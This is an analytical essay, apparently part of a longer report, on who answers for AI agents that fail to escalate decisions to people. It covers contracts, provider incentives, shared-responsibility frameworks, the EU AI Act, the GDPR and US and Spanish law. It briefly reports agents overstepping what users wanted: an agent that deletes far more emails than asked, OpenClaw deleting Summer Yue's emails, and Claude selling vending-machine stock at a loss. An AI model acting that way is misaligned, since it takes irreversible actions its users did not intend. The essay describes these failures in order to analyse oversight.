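If the $180 refund was a mistake, the shop will want to know whose mistake it was. Several organisations have published frameworks that split an agent into parts and assign responsibility for each. But the contract the shop accepted when it signed up makes the shop answer for nearly everything its agents do. A platform provider that is paid only when its agent finishes a conversation also has a reason to want fewer escalations than the shop needs.

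### A model from cloud computing

The frameworks adapt an idea from cloud computing called shared responsibility. The cloud provider secures the computers and software it runs, and the customer secures the data it stores there and decides who can reach it. *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained* (Pik, 2026) describes how Deep Root Analytics exposed 198 million American voter records in 2017 by misconfiguring its storage on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's systems worked and included access controls that Deep Root had not turned on.

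It is fair to hold a customer responsible for that kind of mistake, because the customer could have checked. Storage is either public or private, the setting always means the same thing, and anyone can test it from another computer. The shop's instruction to check with a colleague "if anything looks unusual" has no fixed meaning. Its effect depends on a model that the shop can't inspect and the provider may replace, so the manager has to predict how that model will behave to configure the agent well.

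The model provider can't always tell which actions are consequential. In a March submission to NIST, the US standards agency, Anthropic (2026) points out that this often depends on information the model doesn't have. A $180 refund on day 41 might be routine at one shop and a breach of policy at another.

The submission also describes failures in which no part of the system breaks. A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions. The agent deletes everything that fits either one. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it has stayed within its permissions. Anthropic argues that NIST's frameworks have no category for this kind of failure.

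The shop's refund belongs in the same category, so a framework that looks for the part that failed will not find one.

### Who writes the escalation rules

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment it runs in. Approval rules, such as an instruction to flag any expense over $100, belong to the harness. Pik, a founder of Backslash, presents this as a responsibility model in which the model provider owns the model and the customer owns the other three layers. Backslash sells security software for those three layers. Anthropic doesn't name an owner for any of the four, and says security depends on the choices of every party involved.

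Ownership of the harness is especially unclear, because Anthropic has defined "harness" in two ways. In April, it meant the instructions and guardrails the model works under, many of which the shop's manager writes. In the March submission, it meant the software that manages prompts, formats tool calls and keeps the agent running, which a low-code customer never touches. The manager wrote the sentence about unusual cases, but the platform provider decided that one switch would control both order notes and refunds. Pik's division would make the shop responsible for both the sentence and the switch.

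The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project on AI security, is more specific about escalation. On platforms where customers build agents, it makes the customer responsible for override policies and escalation rules, and the provider responsible for override mechanisms and monitoring dashboards. The shop would decide that refunds above $100 need a colleague's approval, and the platform provider would supply a mechanism that can hold those refunds.

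This split is sensible, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the default that applies when the customer makes no choice. CoSAI also expects model providers to publish benchmarks and known weaknesses. These would give the shop some idea of the model's error rate, although a general benchmark is a poor guide to how often the model will get disputes about boots wrong.

CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component. The aim is to end a familiar cycle in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider points to the customer, and the application team cites the limits of the model. The difficulty is that accountability in the framework also moves as the agent becomes more autonomous:

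| Human role | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Starts each action | The user or the organisation |
| Approves plans, or actively supervises | The application developer |
| Handles exceptions, or reviews afterwards | The application developer and the agent platform's provider together |

At the scale's highest levels, the organisation is still accountable for the agent's boundaries and escalation policies. When the shop's manager changed the gate to "Never ask", the human role shrank from approving actions to handling exceptions. On this scale, that change moved part of the accountability to the platform provider, even though the provider had no say in the decision and its contract stayed the same. The last row also makes two parties jointly accountable, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that only one party should be.

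It is also unclear who the application developer is. CoSAI includes people who add a model to a product with only light customisation, such as writing prompts, which describes the support manager. But it also lists ChatGPT as finished software, and holds the developer of such software accountable for the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. A workspace agent that the manager builds inside ChatGPT fits both descriptions.

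The framework seems to be written for larger companies. In its example intervention plan, "Senior AI Ops" staff pause an agent that breaches policy, and a security chief or another executive orders an emergency shutdown. At the shop, the support manager fills all of these roles.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, previously divided 247 control objectives among five roles, from the cloud provider to the customer. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) adds an Agent Owner, which bears ultimate accountability for everything the agent does, however autonomous it becomes, and can't delegate that accountability. If the shop is the Agent Owner, it remains accountable after the manager chooses "Never ask", whereas under CoSAI's scheme it would share that accountability. The alliance's rule is better for an affected person, who always has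 someone to complain to, but CoSAI's gives the platform provider more reason to care how its agents behave.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also holds the organisation that deploys an agent accountable. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the most detail about what should escalate. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and atypical actions, and suggests that users might set their own limits, such as an amount above which a purchase needs approval. It counts payments as irreversible, so a colleague would have approved or refused the boots refund. Taken literally, the same advice would send every $10 laces refund to a colleague, which the cost rule supports only when the agent is less than 60% sure.

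For riskier actions, IMDA prefers software controls to instructions that an agent may not retain. It recommends refusing an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. It also advises organisations to watch for approval fatigue by measuring how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they answer. The shop could collect both figures itself.

IMDA's advice about suppliers is harder to follow. It recommends disclosures about what the agent can do and contracts that spell out each side's obligations. If the agent remains too opaque, the organisation should consider another product or limit what the agent does. A mid-sized shop probably can't rewrite its supplier's contract, but it can choose not to let the agent handle payments.

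One of IMDA's case studies shows how a well-informed company sets its escalation thresholds. Dayos, which makes automation software, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, now go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. But Dayos is both the configuring organisation and the provider that built the platform, so it has information about the agent that the shop would have to request from a supplier.

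### What the contract assigns to the customer

None of these frameworks specifies who pays for a failure. CoSAI leaves the consequences to contracts, regulation and company policy, and advises organisations to write its responsibility tables into their supplier contracts. PointGuard AI's *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire* predicts that providers are unlikely to accept most of the responsibility without pressure from regulators or the market. PointGuard sells AI security products and benefits from this worry, but OpenAI's terms support the prediction.

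OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make customers responsible for what agents do on their behalf. Customers must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including clear instructions, suitable limits and a review of what the agent does. These clauses cover OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, and related agentic features, presumably including workspace agents. In effect, the contract requires the shop to choose a sound escalation threshold but does not help it work one out.

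The same terms make people who build GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) "solely responsible" for their configurations and for any output based on them. Responsibility for output is more demanding, because output depends on the model as well as on what the builder chose.

In the May 2025 version of its general services agreement, OpenAI promises that the service will work, in all material respects, as documented. It doesn't promise accurate output, and customers must judge whether the output suits their purpose. The legal distinction is therefore close to the technical one between an enforced rule and an instruction. OpenAI may be in breach of contract if a documented approval gate fails to hold a refund, but probably not if the model misjudges what counts as "unusual".

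| Why the wrong refund went out | Likely position under OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|
| The gate was on "Always ask" but didn't hold the payment | Possible breach by OpenAI, with capped compensation |
| The manager had chosen "Never ask" | The shop's responsibility |
| The model saw nothing unusual | The shop's responsibility |
| A new model pauses less often than the old one | The shop's responsibility, with a right to leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do |
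| The feature was still in beta | The shop's responsibility, because OpenAI excludes liability for beta features |

The right to leave is narrow. OpenAI gives a customer five business days after notice of such an update to say that it is leaving. A model that escalates less often may not count as a reduction, and might even be seen as an improvement.

Even when OpenAI is at fault, compensation is limited. Neither side owes the other more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence. Suppose the shop paid $7,200 over that period and a broken gate releases 200 mistaken refunds of $200 each. The shop loses $40,000 and can recover at most $7,200. Lost profits are also generally excluded, so the shop couldn't claim for the sales it loses if a regular customer leaves.

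An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs when an outsider brings a claim. OpenAI's indemnity covers claims that the service infringes intellectual property, and its service terms extend that to output for business customers. The output protection doesn't apply if the customer disabled, ignored or didn't use relevant safety features. Neither promise covers a shopper's complaint that an agent wrongly refused a refund.

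The customer's indemnity to OpenAI is broader. It covers claims related to the customer's content, its applications and any use that breaks the agreement, and the liability cap doesn't apply to indemnities. If a shopper sued OpenAI over the shop's agent, the shop might have to cover the whole claim. But the cap would limit the shop to $7,200 if it sued OpenAI over the $40,000.

It is reasonable to make the shop responsible for the access it grants and the limits it sets. OpenAI sells the same service to companies whose agents write meeting notes and to companies whose agents move money, and only the customer knows which accounts it connected. A provider that accepted every loss would have to charge the first group for the risks of the second. The argument is much weaker for the model's tendency to carry on when it should stop, because only the provider can measure and change that tendency.

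### A threshold set by contract

Since November 20, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have included an escalation rule that prohibits customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers actions, decisions and transactions that materially affect a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests. Sensitive areas include employment, housing, credit, insurance, education and medicine. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, the August 2025 revision of Anthropic's policy similarly stresses human oversight in legal, health, financial and insurance uses.

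OpenAI's rule almost certainly doesn't cover a refund for a pair of boots, but it does cover an agent that rejects job applicants, which a configurer in the personnel department could build with the same menus. The rule's threshold depends on the consequence for a person, whereas the threshold in OpenAI's builder depends on the action the agent takes in an app. An agent uses the same email action to send a rejection as it does to send a receipt. If the configurer sets that action to "Never ask", both messages go out without approval, although only the rejection breaks the policy.

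To enforce the rule, the builder would need another model to judge what the email means. OpenAI says that it monitors use and enforces its policies, with penalties that include loss of access. Monitoring can stop a customer from continuing, but only after the first applicants have received their rejections.

Under the services agreement, a customer that violates OpenAI's policies loses its protection against claims for indirect losses, and OpenAI may suspend it. But a personnel manager who has never read the policies will see no warning in an ordinary approval setting.

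The policy also leaves "human review" undefined, so a manager who clicks "approve" after eight seconds might satisfy it as well as one who reads each application for ten minutes. OpenAI's guidance for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, calls for "human involvement" in automated decisions in sensitive areas, which could mean even less scrutiny. Measuring rejection rates and response times, as IMDA suggests, would help distinguish real review from a formality, but OpenAI's policy has no such test.

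OpenAI can also change this threshold. It announced the current wording on October 21 and described part of the update as a clarification of the requirements for high-stakes uses. The update took effect 30 days later. A company whose agent had been acting alone in one of the listed areas might have needed a reviewer by then, even if it had calculated that the agent didn't need one. Statutory duties apply separately, so a company that complies with the policy may still break the law.

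### Two disputes about whose setting it was

Two disputes show how providers use the division of responsibility when someone finds a problem. In 2025, security researchers showed that the default settings of ServiceNow's agents were unsafe, and ServiceNow said the behaviour was intended. In 2026, Salesforce reportedly said that a problem found in its agents was specific to the customer's configuration.

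The argument for the researchers in the ServiceNow case is that many customers never change a default, so an unsafe one exposes them to a risk they didn't choose. ServiceNow's argument is that its product worked as designed and that customers can choose other settings. Both can be true, because an intended behaviour may still be a bad default. Calling the behaviour intended also makes it harder to blame the customer, because it confirms that the provider chose it.

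CoSAI's framework leaves responsibility for defaults unclear. It lists ServiceNow's agents as finished software, for which the provider handles application design and safety systems and the customer handles configuration. A default falls under both parties' responsibilities, since the provider designs it and it then becomes the customer's configuration. IMDA leans towards making the customer act. In a case study on OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, it tells organisations to review and tighten settings that are permissive by default. That is good advice for a company with a security team, but a support manager may not know that these settings exist.

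Salesforce's position has some merit, because the same setting can be harmless in an agent that reads public help pages and dangerous in one that reads customer records, and only the customer knows which records it connected. The position is more convincing when the configuration was unusual. A customer that overrode a warning bears most of the responsibility. But if the customer followed the ordinary set-up steps, thousands of others may have the same configuration, and the problem is in the product.

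Under terms like OpenAI's, the customer would bear the loss whether the provider attributed a problem to intended behaviour or to the customer's configuration. Intended behaviour probably matches the documentation, so it would not breach the contract, and the customer is responsible for the configuration. The provider therefore has a financial reason to give one of these explanations, even when it is accurate.

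### What an escalation costs each party

Some customer-service platforms charge for each conversation that the agent resolves. Suppose the shop's platform charges $1 for a resolved conversation and nothing for one that the agent hands to an employee, whose time costs the shop $4. Each handoff costs the platform provider $1 in revenue, and the provider has already paid for the computing. A handoff costs the shop $3 more than a resolved conversation, because the shop pays $4 for the employee's time but saves the $1 fee.

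The fee changes the shop's threshold. If f is the fee and the reviewer is always right, acting costs f + (1 − p) × L on average and a handoff costs c, so the shop should escalate when

p < 1 − (c − f)/L.

If an error costs $40, the fee raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.925. It makes handoffs slightly more attractive to the shop and less attractive to the provider, which earns its $1 whether the agent's decision is right or wrong.

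Now suppose the provider adjusts the agent so that it keeps 100 more conversations a day. The result for the shop depends on how often the agent is right in those conversations:

| Agent is right | Provider's extra revenue | Review costs saved by the shop | Extra fees | Cost of errors | Shop's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | $100 | $400 | $100 | $120 | $180 gain |
| 92.5% | $100 | $400 | $100 | $300 | None |
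| 82% | $100 | $400 | $100 | $720 | $420 loss |

The provider earns the same in every row. In the last row, the shop loses $420 a day, but its reports look better at first because it sees the drop in handoffs immediately and finds the wrong refunds later.

With an approval gate, the agent keeps the conversation, so the platform may still count it as resolved and charge for it. If it does, the shop pays the $1 fee whether or not it asks for a review, and its threshold returns to 0.90. The provider loses nothing from the pause unless the customer gives up waiting. A provider that charges this way would have good reason to discourage handoffs but little reason to discourage approval gates.

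The contract's definition of "resolved" also affects what the shop pays for and when the platform has reason to hand a case over. If a shopper stops replying because the agent's answer was useless, a platform that treats silence as success will charge the shop. A platform that charges only when the shopper confirms that the problem is solved has a stronger reason to hand over cases the agent can't solve. The boots refund would still count as resolved, because a shopper who receives money the shop didn't owe will confirm.

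A provider that pushes this too far may lose customers. Anthropic argues that market incentives broadly favor better security, because large companies and regulated industries demand guarantees before they use agents for sensitive work. That is plausible for a bank with a purchasing department and its own auditors. The shop has less bargaining power and too few disputed refunds to tell a good agent from an overconfident one.

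Vendor guidance, like pricing, can push customers to escalate less. Microsoft tells Copilot Studio customers that the "ideal goal" is to raise the deflection rate, the share of conversations the agent handles without passing them to a person. Most of the method it recommends is sound. The customer finds the topics that escalate most often, reads a sample of those conversations and fixes the causes.

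In Microsoft's example, ten customers asked about an order and ended up with a human. Seven had a missing package, but the agent only repeated the order details. Two had orders in several shipments and saw information about only some of the shipments, and one had entered the wrong order number. Microsoft suggests adding a topic for missing packages, giving fuller shipping information and checking the order number. Changes like these leave nobody worse off because they reduce escalations by solving more problems.

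The deflection rate doesn't separate such a change from a harmful one, because it would also rise if the shop told the agent to refund every damaged pair of boots without asking. Microsoft's dashboard puts a red bar on any topic that escalates more often than average, with advice to work on those topics first. In an illustration, a returns topic escalates in 75% of sessions. If most of those cases involve $180 boots, for which the cost rule requires the agent to be about 98% sure, 75% may be the right rate. The dashboard shows how often the agent escalated but not the cost of the errors those escalations prevented.

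Microsoft accepts that an agent can't avoid escalation when a customer asks directly for a person. But on another page, Microsoft lists ways to "deflect the user from reaching the human agent" after that request. The agent can check opening hours and the length of the queue, and transfer the customer only if somebody is free. Otherwise it can offer email, a scheduled call or a support ticket.

The advice is reasonable as customer service, because at midnight a ticket is more useful than a transfer to an empty desk. But Microsoft describes the result as an improvement in the deflection rate, which is misleading as a measure of success because a colleague still has to deal with the ticket in the morning. That costs the shop about the same $4. A manager who sets the agent's threshold by the deflection rate would count the conversation as handled by the agent.

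## What does regulation require of the provider and of the customer?

The EU's AI Act sets no confidence threshold for an agent refunding $180 for split boots, and its rules on human oversight probably don't apply to refunds. They would apply if the shop's personnel department used the same low-code builder to screen job applicants. The cost rule counts only the company's losses, so it gives little weight to a good applicant who never gets an interview, and much of the law on escalation exists to protect people in that position.

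### Which agents count as high-risk

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definition of an AI system already covers them, although the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU, so it can apply to an American shop with European customers.

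The duties on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes that list as exhaustive, and refunds for shoes are not on it. The shop's agent might count as high-risk if it also decided which shoppers could pay in instalments, because the list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness.

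Some of the Act still applies to the refund agent. Since August 2, 2026, shoppers have had a general right to know that they are dealing with an AI, and the Act bans harmful manipulation in any system. Neither rule affects when the agent has to stop and ask a person.

Screening job applicants is on the list. One of the draft's examples is a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, who can review or override the ranking. The European Commission still considers the tool high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. A personnel manager therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding an approval gate, though the gate may help the company comply with them.

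An agent that only converts CVs to one file format, or sorts degrees into standard categories, could qualify for the exception for narrow or preparatory tasks, but one that scores applicants' suitability could not. The exception also doesn't apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate traits such as performance or reliability. If one agent sorts the degrees and passes them to another that ranks the applicants, the two count as a single high-risk system under the draft.

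The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a shortage of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act. Without a standard on oversight, each provider must work out for itself what oversight the Act requires.

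### What the provider designs and the customer does

Under the Act's text on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must design it before sale so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context in which the customer uses it.

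The provider of an agent that screens applicants might make the software hold every rejection until a recruiter releases it. Or it might tell the employer to have a recruiter read each application before the agent sends a rejection. The Act allows either and sets no confidence threshold for escalation.

Under the Act, the reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and recognize the danger of relying on it too readily. The reviewer must also be able to override a result and stop the system with a button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state. Typed orders like those Summer Yue sent to OpenClaw would be a poor substitute for that button. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in limits that the system itself can't override (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital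 73*). This is close to a legal preference for enforced rules over instructions to the model, though a recital only helps to interpret the binding text.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the customer, or deployer, to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think that even correct use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

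The terms "competence" and "support" could matter a good deal in practice. Suppose 600 people apply for a job and the agent proposes to reject 500. A recruiter would need a little over an hour to review the proposed rejections at eight seconds each, or 83 hours at ten minutes each. An employer that allows one afternoon for the review has probably not given the recruiter the necessary support, but the Act sets no minimum review time and lets deployers organise their own staff.

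*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the gap is larger, because the Act requires the provider to specify oversight measures but doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to carry them out. This seems too pessimistic for simple measures. If the instructions tell the employer to have a recruiter read every application, an employer that skips this is not following the instructions. Article 26 also mentions deployers "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider".

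The objection is stronger when the instructions are vague. A provider that writes "ensure appropriate human review" gives the employer almost no guidance. A low-code platform has some excuse for this, because it may not know whether a customer will use the agent for hiring or for meeting notes. The division of duties works best for a single-purpose product, whose provider can foresee the decisions and say which need human review.

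Changes to the model also make compliance harder. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that system providers need detailed information about the underlying model to design oversight, and that the Act's disclosure rules for model providers don't guarantee they'll get it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. A scheduled move from one model to another is traceable because the provider can test both, but a system that silently chooses a different model for each request would be harder to defend.

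The same paper recommends that providers begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. A low-code builder could probably generate the first three from its own settings, but only the employer can supply the list of affected persons.

### Who is the provider when a customer repurposes a builder?

A personnel manager who types "score each CV from 1 to 10 and reject anyone below 6" into a general-purpose builder may have made their employer a provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, a customer can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

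The third fits the personnel manager, so the employer would take over the provider's duties, including technical documentation, risk management and the design of human oversight. A company that bought a low-code builder because it had no engineers probably could not fulfil these duties.

The Act requires the original provider to cooperate. Since the amendment, this explicitly includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a restriction could have all the duties without any right to the information it needs to meet them.

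All this assumes that hiring was not part of the builder's intended purpose. The draft guidelines make that assumption hard to defend for many general-purpose products. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

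| What the platform provider tells customers | Likely provider of the hiring agent under the draft | Help the employer can demand |
|---|---|---|
| The builder suits any kind of office work | The platform provider | Oversight measures and instructions for use |
| The terms exclude hiring, but the marketing shows an agent ranking CVs | The platform provider | The same |
| The builder is for customer service, with no mention of hiring | The employer | Documents, known failures and access for testing |
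| Every document clearly excludes high-risk uses | The employer | None under the duty to cooperate |

The duty to cooperate would matter mainly in the third row. A general-purpose platform is usually either the provider already or exempt because it has excluded high-risk uses everywhere.

The draft also casts doubt on a common kind of usage policy, which allows high-stakes uses if a person reviews the decisions. OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions, for example, permits hiring agents on that condition, but under the draft a hiring agent is high-risk even with human review. Unless OpenAI's other documents prohibit such uses, the Commission's approach could make OpenAI the provider of a high-risk system.

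The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise uses in recruitment and other listed areas, and may not be able to avoid the high-risk rules by excluding those uses in their terms. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, calls the approach a very significant expansion of those rules. It would help non-expert customers, because it puts the design duty on the company that can change the software. But it might also lead platforms to exclude hiring everywhere, and a customer who configured an agent for hiring anyway would then be worse off than before.

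The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* could still change. The Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026 and took comments until July 23, and the document was still labeled a draft in early September. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the more basic question of whether someone who configures an agent from menus and plain-language instructions has "developed" an AI system. If they have, the employer might be a provider from the start.

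### When the score is already the decision

Applicants in the EU already have some protection before December 2027. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

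Automatic rejection of a job application is a standard example of a significant effect. Refusing a refund for a pair of boots probably isn't significant enough, though refusing a poor customer a refund for a large purchase would be more likely to count.

A hiring agent remains high-risk under the AI Act no matter how many people review its work. But Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not apply when a person makes the real decision. Employers therefore have a reason to put a person at the end of the process, but a weaker reason to give that person enough time to review each case.

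The Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 7, 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. The agency said it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

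The Court wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a score that the lender hadn't calculated and might not understand. SCHUFA, which did understand the score, would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22.

The reasoning carries over fairly well to hiring. Suppose an agent labels 500 applicants "low fit" and a recruiter rejects all of them in an hour. The label has in effect determined the outcome, and a court could well treat it as the decision. The Commission's draft AI Act guidelines give the similar example of a background-check tool that remains high-risk because its output heavily influences who advances, even though human review is formally part of the process.

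The platform provider is not necessarily responsible in the same way as SCHUFA. SCHUFA decided why and how to calculate its scores, which made it a controller, the party with the main duties under the GDPR. A platform that runs an agent on an employer's instructions is usually a processor, which handles personal data on someone else's behalf. The employer would then remain responsible for the automated decision. A provider that calculates its own "employability score" and sells it to many employers would be much closer to SCHUFA.

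The practical test for the person who configures the agent is how often the recruiter departs from the score and why. A recruiter who sees only the score and not the application has no basis for disagreeing with it.

### Rights to reach a human

Some laws set an escalation rule directly. Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025 of December 26, 2025, gives customers the right to speak to a person on request and bars companies from using an answering machine or similar automated system as the only way to get help. It covers large companies, broadly those with at least 250 employees or more than €50 million in turnover, and providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. Companies have until December 28, 2026 to adapt.

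A legislature, rather than a platform, sets this fixed minimum for handoff on request. A covered company that built its agent in Copilot Studio would have to add the missing transfer step to the Escalate topic. A mid-sized shop may be too small for the law to apply, and its customers would then depend on whatever the support manager set up.

Spain's law also generally requires companies to answer 95% of calls requesting a person within three minutes on average. A right to a transfer is of little use if nobody is available to take the call, and companies have to hire enough staff to meet the time limit.

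California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply to significant decisions about employment, lending, housing, education and healthcare, so boots are again not covered. The state's privacy agency finalized the rules in September 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses already using the technology for such decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply. From that date, a covered employer must notify applicants before using the technology, explain its use on request and usually let them opt out. The employer can avoid offering an opt-out by letting applicants appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

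As with Article 22, the duties depend on whether the technology replaces a human decision, but California defines human involvement more precisely. The person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter who rejects 500 people in an hour might meet the first and third conditions but would almost certainly fail the second. A non-expert configurer could use the three conditions as a checklist, which is more than the AI Act or most platforms' settings offer.

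Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and gave people a chance to appeal harmful decisions to a human where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a much narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The new law drops the general duty of care and focuses on information and review. Developers must give deployers documentation of a system's intended uses and limitations. Deployers must tell people about the technology, explain adverse decisions, and offer meaningful human review where that is commercially reasonable. An employer could argue that reviewing 500 rejections costs too much to meet that standard. The law covers technology that materially influences a decision, so a hiring agent can still be covered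 when a recruiter gives final approval.

These rights mostly take effect after the agent has acted, and only if the affected person uses them. An applicant who receives a polite rejection may not suspect a mistake. An approval gate protects even that applicant, provided the reviewer checks the decision.

### Can oversight designed for single decisions work for agents?

Most of these rules are written for an identifiable decision that someone can review, such as a loan approval or a rejection. An agent may take dozens of small steps before anything looks like a decision. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Someone reviewing a single discount might have approved it, but by the end of the month the machine had lost money.

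They argue that Article 14 "presuppose[s] a control framework" that is difficult to establish for agents. A reviewer has to understand what the agent is doing in time to intervene, but agents can act faster than people can follow. Whoever sets the trigger for an emergency stop has to anticipate the event that should set it off. Reversing an action requires an earlier safe state to return to, and there is none after an agent has emailed 500 applicants. Close supervision also removes much of the reason for using an agent.

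Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report similar concerns from a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia. They say that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. A recruiter may have the authority but see only a final ranking, when the mistake occurred several steps earlier in a tool run by another company. The workshop concluded, less pessimistically than *Regulating AI Agents*, that the law already contains many of the relevant duties and that the main task is to make them work across a chain of suppliers.

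Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the best reply to the sceptics in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They agree with them that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of an agent, and that looking only at overall patterns catches some harms too late. They propose moving much of the oversight to before the agent acts. A person writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must escalate. The agent works within this agenda, and afterwards the person inspects what happened and revises it for the next run.

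In one example, a research leader's agent handles dozens of emails an hour. She can't approve each reply without doing the work herself, but she can decide beforehand that the agent may decline routine invitations and must send her anything that involves unpublished results. On this view, setting an escalation threshold is itself an act of oversight, which includes arranging for human review during the work.

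Baum and colleagues say this arguably satisfies Article 14. The text partly supports them, because it allows measures the provider builds in before the system reaches the market and ties oversight to the system's autonomy. But Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use. Baum and colleagues answer that configuring an agent for a task is part of its use, and that escalation conditions keep a person available during the work. That answer is persuasive if software enforces the conditions. If they are only instructions to the model, the reviewer hears about a problem only when the model follows them, and a regulator could fairly say that nobody is in a position to intervene.

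An agent's speed is also less of an obstacle than the sceptics suggest when most of the consequences come from one step. It can read 600 applications in a minute, but if software holds the rejection emails until a recruiter releases them, no applicant loses anything before then. The recruiter therefore doesn't have to follow the agent's reasoning in real time.

One weakness of the reply is that it assumes whoever writes the agenda is like the research leader, who knows her correspondence, writes the rules and inspects the results. In a business, the platform provider, an administrator, a configurer and a recruiter share those jobs. The evidence on rule-writing is also discouraging. In Yan's study, people who wrote rules blocked less overreach than people who decided on each action, although the rule-writers had no chance to inspect the results and revise their rules.

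Baum and colleagues identify four places where such oversight can fail: the person specifies the wrong rule, the system translates it badly, the agent doesn't comply, or nobody inspects the outcome properly. The AI Act gives the provider some responsibility for translation and compliance. Specifying the rule and inspecting the outcome fall largely to the customer, and the person who configures the agent may have no training in either. The Act requires deployers to support the AI literacy of staff who operate these systems, but a general course won't teach a personnel manager to judge whether "reject anyone below 6" is a good rule.

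Inspection matters most for harms that no single case reveals. If an agent scores older applicants half a point too low, each rejection may look defensible, and a recruiter who reads them one by one could approve them all. To detect the bias, somebody would have to compare scores across hundreds of applications. The employer needs the agent's logs to do this, but Article 26 requires employers to keep logs, for at least six months, only "to the extent such logs are under their control". On a hosted low-code platform, the provider may control the logs.

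## Who pays when an agent should have escalated and did not?

The shop bears the whole loss when its agent wrongly grants a refund, so it has good reason to set that threshold carefully. When the agent wrongly refuses one, most of the loss falls on the shopper. The shop will take that loss into account only if shoppers can make it pay.

### A loss the shop doesn't count

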